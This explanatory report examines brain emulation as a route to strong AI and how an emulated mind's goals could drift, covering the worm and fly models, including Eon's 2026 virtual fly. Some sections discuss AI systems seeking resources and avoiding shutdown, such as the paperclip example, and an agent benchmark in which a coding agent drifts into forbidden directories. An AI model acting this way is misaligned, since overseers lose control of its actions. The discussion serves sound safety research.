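# Brain Emulation as a Route to Strong AI, and How an Emulated Mind's Goals Could Drift

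## What brain emulation, strong AI and goal drift are

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain. It copies the brain's parts and how they interact in enough detail that the model should behave as the brain would. This is informally called "uploading". Some researchers have proposed emulation as a way to build an AI system as capable as a human without first working out what intelligence is, because a good enough copy would have the original's abilities.

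An emulation should also inherit the original person's goals, which is part of its appeal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, mentions the hope that AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align with human values. But people's goals change over a lifetime, and an emulation might run for longer than that, contain copying errors, and face conditions no brain has met. An emulation of a decent person could perhaps end up pursuing one aim no matter how much it hurt everyone else, even without wishing anyone harm. None of this has been tested, because nobody has emulated a human brain.

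### Emulation and its look-alikes

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level workings of another program or machine. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap whose definitions the 2025 survey adopts, applied the term to brains and distinguished it from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the chain of causes and effects inside the system that produces those results.

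They also define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. Let $x(t)$ be the state of the brain at time $t$, and $I$ the input reaching it. A rule $f$ gives the next state, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$. The model has its own state $X$ and rule $F$. It simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is the same rule as $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states.

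Two calculator programs illustrate the difference. One stores the answer to every sum up to 100 + 100, while the other carries out addition. Both print 42 for 17 + 25, and no test within the stored range will distinguish them. But the first program cannot answer 117 + 25, because that sum is not stored.

Even a successful emulation would not behave exactly like its original. Brains are noisy and quite possibly chaotic, so small differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original if it had been subject to the same noise. This makes goal drift harder to detect, because there is no single correct future to compare the emulation's later choices with.

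No practical model copies everything, so the definition also has to specify a level of detail. A modeller can treat each neuron as a single point that fires or stays silent, divide it into compartments, or simulate individual molecules. Nobody yet knows which level a faithful copy requires. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of their survey, sets a minimum. The model must cover nearly all the neurons and follow an accurate connectome (a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them). It must also include different cell types, represent each neuron at least as a point, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. A "whole brain" has to include at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume; in the earlier edition, the threshold was 90% of the neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons,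 so a model could lack more than four billion of them and still count as whole. A model that meets the minimum is only a candidate, and the survey treats its accuracy as a separate question.

That list does not include learning rules, the processes by which neurons and synapses change with experience over minutes to years. A model without them could meet the minimum yet never form a lasting memory or a new ambition. Sandberg and Bostrom set a stricter standard, under which an emulation typical of its species must show the full human capacity to learn, and an emulation of an individual must keep most of that person's memories and skills. An AI system meant to do a human's work would need this capacity to learn, which also makes it possible for the system's goals to change.

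To build such a model, researchers need to be able to record brain activity, map the brain's wiring, and model both on a computer. Recording requires a living brain. Mapping destroys the brain, because researchers fix it chemically and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. They then image the slices and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The wiring shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues explain that modellers use the recordings to fill that gap. Modellers can also hold back some recordings to test whether the model predicts them.

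An imitation of a person built from text needs none of this. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model, a system that learns to predict text, trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would recall the event or report that it could not. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain, or the writer's motives. The model can state the diarist's principles in the diarist's own words, but this is poor evidence of what the diarist would do under a temptation that never came up.

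Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any individual's brain. A partial emulation comes closer to copying a brain, but it reproduces only some of the brain's useful mechanisms, not a whole person. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) treat the two as one category, separate from whole brain emulation. They warn that such a system could have human patterns of thought but lack human motivations, which might make safe goals harder to achieve.

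Large language models are even further from brain emulation. Engineers call their networks "neural", but these networks typically have one type of unit and no wiring taken from a real brain. These models are the main example of non-brain-like AI, meaning AI whose design did not come from brain data.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" to mean the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to the weaker view that the computer is a useful tool for studying the mind. To argue against the strong view, he imagined himself locked in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, but he would still not understand any Chinese. He argued that a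 computer following the same instructions would understand no more than he did.

An early objection to Searle's argument was that a program could reproduce every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and would therefore understand Chinese. Searle replied by imagining a man who opens and closes water valves according to a rulebook. Each water connection stands for a synapse, and correct Chinese answers come out at the end, yet neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the program copies the formal pattern of the firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. People who work on emulation also talk of copying causal dynamics, but they mean the rule that carries one brain state into the next, whereas Searle means a power of the physical brain that no such rule supplies by itself.

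Many philosophers reject Searle's conclusion, and the dispute remains open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* covers the main replies, including that the understanding belongs to the whole system, or to a new mind that the running program creates, so the ignorance of the man in the room is irrelevant.

Searle's argument also leaves open how such a machine would act, since it starts by granting that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. This report uses "strong AI" in its other sense, to mean an AI system at least as capable as a human across almost all cognitive tasks, whether or not it experiences anything. Many people now call this artificial general intelligence. If Searle is right, an emulation might understand nothing and still run a company as well, or as ruthlessly, as the person it copies.

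### Harm without malice

A system that runs a factory might score plans only by the number of units they produce. Suppose Plan A produces 100 units and harms no one, while Plan B produces 101 units and harms fifty people. The system picks B, without malice, because its score counts the extra unit but not the harm.

Adding harm to the score helps only if harm is weighted heavily enough. Suppose each injured person subtracts $w$ units from a plan's score. Plan B now scores $101 - 50w$ and plan A still scores 100, so the system prefers A when $w$ is above 0.02 and B when it is below. If $w$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the system switches from A to B, even though it values units as much as it did before. A brain probably doesn't compute a single score like this, but the example suggests how an emulated person could become dangerous without acquiring any new desire. It would be enough for a concern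 that used to hold another desire in check to weaken.

In writing on AI risk, a system is unfriendly if it harms people by pursuing its goals, whether or not it intends the harm.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, have argued that the problem extends well beyond badly scored factories. Whatever a system's goal, more money, energy and computing power will usually give it more plans to choose from, and it can't carry out any of them if someone has switched it off. Most goals therefore give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, which researchers call instrumental goals because they are means to an end. Omohundro's example, as Barrett and Baum relate it, is an AI that simply aims to play chess well and hoards the world's resources to improve its game. Bostrom's better-known example is an AI that aims to make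 as many paperclips as possible. Once it has enough power, it turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips and the means of making them.

The strength of this reasoning depends on the goal. A system that has to make 100 units and then stop has much less use for the world's resources than one meant to make as many as possible. Barrett and Baum also note the opposing view that sufficiently intelligent minds would become altruistic and cooperative, partly for game-theoretic reasons. They describe this view as disputed, and neither side has a superintelligent system to study.

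Humans are a partial test of the argument. They like money and dislike dying, but most don't sacrifice fifty neighbours for a little more money, because they also care about other things and because other people can stop them. An accurate emulation would start with the same mixture of motives but might not keep it.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is a change over time in what a system actually pursues, away from what it pursued, or was meant to pursue, at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it more narrowly for agents built on language models, as the tendency to deviate over time from the goal in the agent's instructions. In their example, a coding agent is allowed to change only certain files and does so at first, but gradually starts working in forbidden directories too. They judge drift by behaviour and make no claim about what happens inside the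 model. That seems sensible for emulations as well, since people's reports of their own motives are unreliable.

Other failures can look like drift from the outside, such as when a goal is wrong from the start. If the factory's owners want working units but tell the system to measure output by the number of boxes leaving the gate, it may ship empty boxes from the first day without its goal having changed.

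A system can also pursue a fixed goal by harmful means. Suppose the owners do want units, and the system has always scored plans by units alone. For ten years, plan A is the best plan available. Then a new machine makes plan B possible, and the system switches to it because it yields more units, even though it harms the neighbours. It looks to them as if the system has turned on them, but only its options have changed. In practice, this case overlaps with that of a badly chosen goal, because leaving harm out of the score was arguably a mistake from the start.

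The system may instead get worse at forecasting. It still gives harm full weight, but it wrongly predicts that plan B will hurt no one, so it chooses plan B and fifty people get hurt. One can test for this by giving the system an accurate forecast. If only its forecasting has decayed, it will go back to plan A, whereas a system whose concern for harm had faded would still choose plan B.

Arike and colleagues use a baseline to separate goal drift from ordinary incompetence. They give an agent a job in a simulated stock-trading firm, run it with and without pressure to abandon its assigned goal, and count only the drop in performance under pressure as drift. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal when it isn't under pressure and 60% when it is, its drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The score excludes the 20% that the agent failed to invest properly without pressure.

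An emulation could offer an unusually good baseline of this kind, because its makers could store a copy on the first day and, years later, give the stored copy and the running one the same choice. All the copies descended from one emulation form a lineage, and its branches may drift in different ways.

Goals can drift when a system starts pursuing an instrumental goal, such as money or power, for its own sake, a failure that Arike and colleagues call intrinsification. The example of misers suggests that human brains are capable of it. Drift can also be for the better, as when an emulated person gives up an old feud. A system that never drifts may still be dangerous, such as a paperclip maker with perfectly stable but wrong goals. Barrett and Baum list goal stability, which means keeping the same goals through rounds of self-improvement, separately from goal safety.

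### What stands in for a human emulation

No human emulation exists. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues judged that work on mouse and human brains was at the proof-of-concept stage and that meaningful progress was limited to small animals such as the fruit fly. Researchers have already used the fly's wiring to build models of its whole brain, but as of 2025 nobody had yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any organism. The evidence on how an emulated person's goals would hold up is therefore indirect, and there are five kinds.

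Philosophical and technical arguments can establish what would follow if someone made an accurate copy of a brain, but not that anyone can make one. Animal experiments test whether a model built from a brain's wiring predicts what the animal does, but a fly's feeding is very different from a person's loyalties. Engineering estimates help predict the cost and date of a human emulation, but almost nothing about its motives. Clinical observation is more relevant, because doctors have seen people's goals change after injury, disease or treatment altered their brains. But those patients had living brains and bodies, and nobody could copy them or restore an earlier version. Experiments on AI agents let researchers watch goals shift under controlled conditions and repeat the run as often as they like, but these systems may work very differently from a brain.

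## The argument that copying a brain could produce strong AI

The case for emulation starts from the human brain, which shows that general intelligence can exist in a physical object. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, lists the four steps of the argument that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in 2010. The first three are that the human brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it before long, and that if we emulate it, there will be AI. The fourth concludes that there will be AI before long, unless something such as a global catastrophe prevents it.

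Most of the difficulty is in the second step. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. They do so through the way their parts affect one another, and anything with the same causal organisation, at some level of detail, would have the same abilities.
3. People can scan a brain at that level of detail, and a computer can run the resulting model.
4. So a good enough copy would have human abilities.

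Few critics reject the first premise, although people also think with the help of notebooks, phones and colleagues, which some philosophers count as parts of the mind. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a sceptical assessment of emulation, considers this a small obstacle, because anyone able to copy a whole brain could also give the copy some objects to work with.

The second premise would fail if brains did something that no computer can do. A common worry is that neurons work with continuous quantities such as voltages, while a computer stores each number in a limited number of bits. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that noise in the brain limits how much precision can matter. Storing a signal in $M$ bits gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about $20\log_{10}(2^M)$ decibels, or roughly $6M$. Electrical recordings from the brain show swings of about a millivolt against background noise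 of tens of microvolts. Even if the noise is only 10 microvolts, the ratio is 100 to 1, or 40 decibels, which seven bits can match.

A few physicists have proposed that thought depends on quantum effects, in which case an ordinary computer might not be enough to emulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence for this. They cite estimates that the relevant quantum states would collapse about ten billion times faster than neurons operate, though defenders of the proposal suggest that something in the cell might protect these states.

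A more serious possibility is that no convenient level of detail exists. Physicists can predict how a laser behaves without following each atom, because the small-scale events affect the large-scale ones only in aggregate, a property called scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small-scale motion too. Brains might lack it too, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains had no scale separation. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) identifies a similar assumption, that a finite list of features and processes is enough to account for all human behaviour, though nobody has such a list.

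### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, and it divides the third premise into scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning has to capture structures as thin as 50 nanometres throughout an entire brain. Electron microscopes can resolve synapses, but they reveal little about the chemistry that determines how a synapse behaves. Scanning would also miss information stored only in ongoing brain activity. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* predicts that the emulation would therefore lose its memories of the time just before the scan, but probably not much else. Coma patients wake up as themselves, and so do some people revived from near-drowning in icy water after their brain activity has stopped.

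Translation turns the images into a model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in damaged sections, trace the neurons and identify their types. It then has to estimate values the images don't show directly, such as how strongly one neuron excites another. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing this on tissue whose function researchers already know. If software can't recover the known function from the images, microscopists will need a different kind of scan.

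A computer simulates the brain by repeatedly updating the state of every component according to local rules, while exchanging signals with a model of a body and its surroundings.

How hard all this is depends on the level of detail. The roadmap adapts a ladder of eleven levels that John Fiala, a workshop participant, proposed:

| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
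| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents within each neuron |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and the products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity and the arrangement of molecules in the cell |
| 10 | Individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Simulating the brain in more detail requires less theory but more computing. At level 1, a modeller has to know what each part of the mind does, which is close to designing an AI from scratch. At level 10, the modeller needs to know little beyond basic mechanics, but has to track about $10^{25}$ molecules.

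In an informal poll, most of the workshop's attendees thought the necessary level was between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were the best guesses of a handful of people, and later work hasn't settled the question. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) write that it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain matter for making AI safe. They expect that simulating the brain in full biophysical detail is many years away.

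The ladder also shows the limits of philosophical argument. If level 5 fails, a defender of emulation can move to level 6, and eventually to individual molecules, where it is hard to believe that anything relevant to behaviour is missing. This is a good case that copying a brain is possible in principle. But each further level makes the project less practical, and only experiments can show which level is detailed enough. The words "before long" in Chalmers's second step are a forecast about those experiments and the cost of computing, which reasoning about machines and minds cannot support.

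### A clear goal and less need for theory

Sandberg and Bostrom claimed that emulation has two advantages over designing an intelligence. The first is that it needs less theory. Researchers need a database of the brain's components and the rules for how each one affects its neighbours, but they don't need to know why the brain as a whole thinks. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that researchers still need some theory to know which data to collect and whether a model is working.

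The second advantage is that researchers can measure their progress. They can emulate a small invertebrate, then a mouse, then a larger mammal, then a person. They can also train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembers the training. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted this with AI research, where they saw no clear way to tell how far researchers were from success.

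Both comparisons look weaker now. The developers of large language models have made rapid progress without a theory of intelligence, because training finds a working network for them, and they can track that progress on thousands of tests. Progress toward emulation is also harder to measure than it looks. Researchers can count the neurons they have mapped, but if emulation turns out to require level 8 instead of level 5, they haven't started making most of the measurements they need.

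A half-finished emulation does not provide half of a person's intelligence. A commenter in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its inventions in a locked room, better lock-picking would yield nothing until the door opened. Scanning and modelling could likewise advance steadily for decades before the resulting abilities arrived all at once.

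Opinion on the route has been sharply divided. In a survey described in the reading group's notes, respondents were asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and could choose several. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but none of the respondents drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

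Mandelbaum mainly argues against the idea that a connectome would be enough. He notes that this map leaves out even the electrical connections between neurons. It also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that alter how neurons respond. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they affect every neuron and synapse.

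Drugs provide his simplest evidence. A sedative can calm an agitated person within minutes, probably without changing any of the wiring. The same connectome can therefore accompany very different states of mind, including differences in mood and motivation that strongly affect what a person does. Hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour, and the connectome doesn't include them.

This seems right, but it refutes only the crudest version of the proposal. Level 5 of the roadmap already includes ion channels and the effects of modulators, and level 6 adds neurotransmitter concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need even the undiscovered neuromodulators. They may have underestimated the work involved. In their summary table, they rate the undiscovered neuromodulators as a minor problem because these should resemble the known ones, but elsewhere they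 call modelling all the interactions "a sizeable challenge". In 2008 they counted more than 200 known neuromodulators and expected researchers to find around 50 more transmitters.

Mandelbaum anticipates the move to a lower level and argues that it gives up what made emulation attractive, because modellers would have to learn far more biology and record far more data. He thinks that having to copy the brain molecule by molecule would make the project unfeasible for the foreseeable future. According to the reading group's notes, the physicist Richard Jones argues that emulation would require molecular simulation.

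The evidence from drugs and hormones shows that a model needs to include something like the concentration of serotonin around a synapse, which is a single number summarising a huge number of molecules. Mandelbaum's examples don't show that a model needs more detail than that, so level 6 might be enough. He doesn't need to prove otherwise, since he concludes only that people should be sceptical, and the advocates haven't shown that level 6 is enough either.

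### Bodies and learning

People deprived of sensation and movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, so an emulation meant to run for long would need a body, either simulated or robotic. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a convincing body, which feels like the original, from an adequate one, which supplies enough of the right signals for the emulation to function. Simulating either kind of body should take much less computing than simulating the brain.

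The spinal cord causes a subtler problem, because it stores some of what people learn about controlling their bodies. An emulation connected to someone else's cord, or to a generic one, might spend months of its own time learning to stand. Scanning the cord along with the brain would avoid this and add little work, since the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons. An emulation with poor control of its body could also still do work such as writing software.

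Learning is a bigger obstacle. Some of the spines on which synapses sit change within hours or days, and the branches of neurons grow and retract over months. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation that only has to run for a few days could probably leave out the birth of new neurons. But a model without any of these slow changes would never learn a new job, so it might be unable to hold one for a year even if it could pass an exam on what the original knew.

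A scan can't supply the missing rules by itself, because it records a brain at one moment and the rules describe how brains change. Researchers have to discover those rules by watching living tissue, and this is the part of emulation that needs the most theory.

### Consciousness and capability

According to *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, perhaps the most debated premise is that an emulation could be conscious, or else that intelligence doesn't require consciousness. These are separate claims, and strong AI needs only the second. Kent also separates them, writing that even if a computer reproduced everything relevant to human behaviour, it wouldn't follow that the computer was conscious, unless one already held that consciousness consists in the right functional organisation.

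Mandelbaum compares three theories of consciousness. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind has a thought about it. Global workspace theory holds that a state is conscious when many other processes, such as speech and reasoning, can use it. A computer could in principle satisfy either condition. The third theory, which the philosopher Ned Block defends, ties consciousness to the brain's particular biology, so an emulation might not be conscious. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the third theory.

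He then argues that a lack of consciousness could make emulations less capable after all. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might want nothing, and a billion brilliant emulations with no motivation would solve no problems. He adds that on many theories a system without desires can't have beliefs either, so emulations might be no more than giant calculators that nobody knew how to control.

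This argument is hard to reconcile with the idea of an accurate emulation. When a person reaches for a pen, something in their brain causes the movement. A model that reproduces those causes will send the same signals to its arm, whether or not it feels any desire for the pen. The missing feeling could make a difference only if it influenced the brain in some way that the model had left out, and then the model would be inaccurate. Mandelbaum's claim that a copy of the wiring alone would omit the chemistry of motivation is more plausible. Such a copy might well sit idle, but the cause would be the missing chemistry, and adding it could fix the problem even if the copy never felt anything.

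### From one emulation to more than human ability

A single emulation running at normal speed would be about as useful as the person it copied. Creating something more powerful depends on what one can do with software. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes several ways to do so.

First, an emulation can be copied. Although the initial emulation may take decades of research, each copy needs only more hardware. Kent points out that a thousand emulations of one person require only one scan, rather than the thousand scans needed to emulate a thousand different people. Copying a good engineer also saves the twenty-odd years it takes to raise and educate another one. Salamon suggests that digital minds could quickly number in the billions if hardware is plentiful by the time the software works.

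Copies of an emulated mind help most when a job divides into parts that they can do at the same time. Adding copies doesn't necessarily improve the quality of their thinking. A thousand copies of an average chess player, conferring over each move, might still lose to a grandmaster, and they would share the original's blind spots.

Running an emulation faster helps with work that has to happen in sequence. In Salamon's example, one side in a technological race is four years ahead when it develops emulation. If its emulations run a thousand times faster than people, they could experience those four years as four thousand and use the time to work on safety.

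That figure holds only if thinking takes up all of the project's time. Suppose thinking takes up a share $p$ of the time and the rest is spent waiting for experiments or deliveries. Speeding up the thinking by a factor of $S$ cuts the total time to a fraction $(1-p) + p/S$ of the original. With $p = 0.9$ and $S = 1{,}000$, a four-year project still takes nearly five months, compared with a day and a half if it were all thinking. Mathematics and software would gain much more than biology.

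The speed of light also limits how fast an emulation can run. Signals take at least a millisecond or so to cross a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that the computers running an emulation in real time can be up to 300 kilometres apart before signals between them take longer than that. At a thousand times real time, the limit shrinks to 300 metres. If computing power is scarce, the first emulations could run slower than a living brain.

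The operator of an emulation could also save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and restore it whenever tiredness or distraction reduced performance. A team could start each morning as copies of its best member, saved when rested and well informed. Each restart erases what the copy has learned since the save, so this suits short tasks better than long projects. Salamon notes that an authoritarian government could use the same technique to keep an emulation's goals from changing.

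Researchers could also experiment on copies of a mind. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for software so tangled that changing one part can break another. Nobody could redesign the brain neatly, but evolution improved it by trying variations. Researchers could alter the biology or education of many copies, keep whichever version worked best and copy it across all their hardware. This would be far quicker than evolution, which needs a generation for each trial. Salamon also warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast", so improving them this way may remove the human character that made emulation appealing.

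Emulations could also design other AI systems. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers draws on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could build a machine better than itself. Emulations wouldn't have to start out smarter than people to begin this process. Salamon argues that if human researchers can eventually build strong AI by some other method, emulated researchers working faster and in greater numbers can do it sooner. She therefore considers a world with emulations unstable, likely to lead either to AI that isn't a copy of anyone or to a lasting halt to research.

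## Experiments so far with simulated worms, flies and people

In 1986, biologists published a connectome, or wiring diagram, of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Connectomics 2.0*, an article in The Transmitter on simulations built from connectomes, dates the field to that map. If a connectome were enough to copy an animal, researchers should have succeeded with this worm first.

### The worm

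OpenWorm is an international open-science project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The team built the software in modules, so that a researcher could replace one part of the model without rebuilding the rest. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the team joined c302, a framework for modelling the neurons, to Sibernetic, a model of the worm's soft body moving through fluid or gel. The team wanted to give biologists a platform for experiments, such as deleting a neuron in software to see what changes.

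A more recent model, BAAIWorm, went further in matching data from real worms. Lei Ma and colleagues published it in December 2024 in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*. They modelled 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, choosing those that earlier studies had linked to sensing and movement. They gathered data on these neurons' shapes, ion channels and connections, along with electrical recordings. The model had the right structure but unrealistic network activity, so they adjusted it to behave more like a living worm's nervous system. The adjusted model then moved a simulated body towards an attractive target in the zigzag path that real worms take.

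So even though the researchers knew the wiring and modelled each neuron in detail, they still had to fit the network to recordings. They then kept its connections fixed, so the simulated worm can't learn from experience as real worms do, and will respond to the target in the same way however many times it gets there.

### A whole fly brain made of identical neurons

A fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 of them, using a much cruder model of each neuron. Every neuron in their model has the same electrical properties. The connectome supplies the number of synapses between each pair, and software predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter, which determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

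The model uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total gets high enough. Two equations describe this, with times in milliseconds:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{\text{rest}})}{20}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, which rests at $v_{\text{rest}} = -52$ millivolts, and $g$ is the input it is receiving. $g$ changes 1.8 milliseconds after a neighbour fires. It rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them if the neighbour is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The voltage drifts towards $v_{\text{rest}} + g$ while $g$ fades. If $v$ reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52, and it does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

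In these equations, a single synapse produces a rise in voltage that peaks at about 0.043 millivolts. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, so it needs input from roughly 160 excitatory synapses at about the same moment. Its voltage returns to rest within a fraction of a second of the last input. The synapses never change, so the model can't store a lasting memory.

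Shiu and colleagues mostly tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. On its own, this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had chosen the value 0.275, the only number they fitted themselves, to make this pathway respond strongly. Their predictions about other neurons, which they checked in living flies, provide better evidence.

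They report that 91% of 164 such predictions agreed with experiments. Most of the predictions came from a screen of 106 types of neuron. For each type, the model predicted whether activating it would make MN9 fire, and the researchers then used light to activate the same type in real flies and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model predicted a response for 11 types, and 10 of them produced one. It predicted no response for the other 95, and was wrong about 4. In total, 101 of the 106 predictions were correct, or 95%. This may be the source of the "95% accuracy" for motor behaviour in a company announcement that Human Progress reposted.

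But only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no response" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. Stronger evidence for the model is that it correctly predicted 10 of the 14, with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this screen was 84%.

One of those predictions was that activating a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e would suppress feeding. Biologists had thought these neurons helped attract flies to low levels of salt, but when Shiu and colleagues activated them in living flies, this did suppress feeding. The model also correctly predicted that activating these neurons would not stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, but that activating bitter-sensing neurons would.

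The model missed the effect of a cell type called Phantom, probably because Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron. All the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. The model also missed the effect of Usnea, which seems to signal with a neuropeptide, a slower-acting chemical that the model leaves out. Hunger and thirst are missing too, so the model can predict that sugar will make a fly lift its proboscis, but not that a fly that has just eaten will be less interested. The 91% figure therefore measures how well the wiring predicts certain reflexes and gives little information about what makes a fly want food.

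### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards some food, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, carries on and starts eating. A display beside it shows neurons lighting up. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, then claimed on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a critique by the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that works on brain emulation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

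The company's own technical account was more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the fly as an integration of existing models:

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Central brain | The 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues, wired from the connectome | Turned taste and touch signals into the firing of output neurons |
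| Vision | An earlier model, partly wired from the connectome and partly trained | Sent activity to the brain model, with little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model based on an X-ray scan of a fly | Simulated 87 joints and their contact with the ground |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies | Carried out the steps of walking and other actions |
| Links between brain and body | Eon's engineers, partly guided by earlier experiments | Decided which neurons triggered which actions, and how strongly |

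The simulation alternates between the brain and the body. Something in the virtual world, such as dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the software reads the activity of a few output neurons. Neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. The controllers turn these signals into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. These movements change what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

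A real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain to the nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon used a handful of these neurons and didn't simulate the nerve cord. Its engineers compare this to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This approach is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it means the wiring of the fly's brain doesn't move its legs in the video. The visual activity, which Eon calls "decorative", comes from a model of the fly's visual system. *FlyHack* (2026), a study of how far such models can be trusted, reports that this one has 64 types of visual neuron and 734 parameters that its makers set by training it to estimate motion.

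The Carboncopies Foundation objects that a body already able to walk and groom can hide a brain model's mistakes, because the body's controller still produces a tidy step when the model sends a badly timed signal. The virtual world may also have been so simple that there was only one sensible thing to do at any moment. Carboncopies would instead check whether activity inside the model matches activity in a living fly, for example in the neurons that track which way the fly is facing. It would also check whether the model carries the memories of one particular fly, and regards a model without them as generic.

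Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the same body might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). Shiu conceded that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

Eon also warns against treating the simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour, and acknowledges that internal state, hormones and learning are largely missing. The demonstration shows that a connectome model can run in a loop with a body and select between a few actions. But Eon describes no comparison with a scrambled connectome, so the video doesn't show how much the real wiring contributed.

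### A worm's brain in a fly's body

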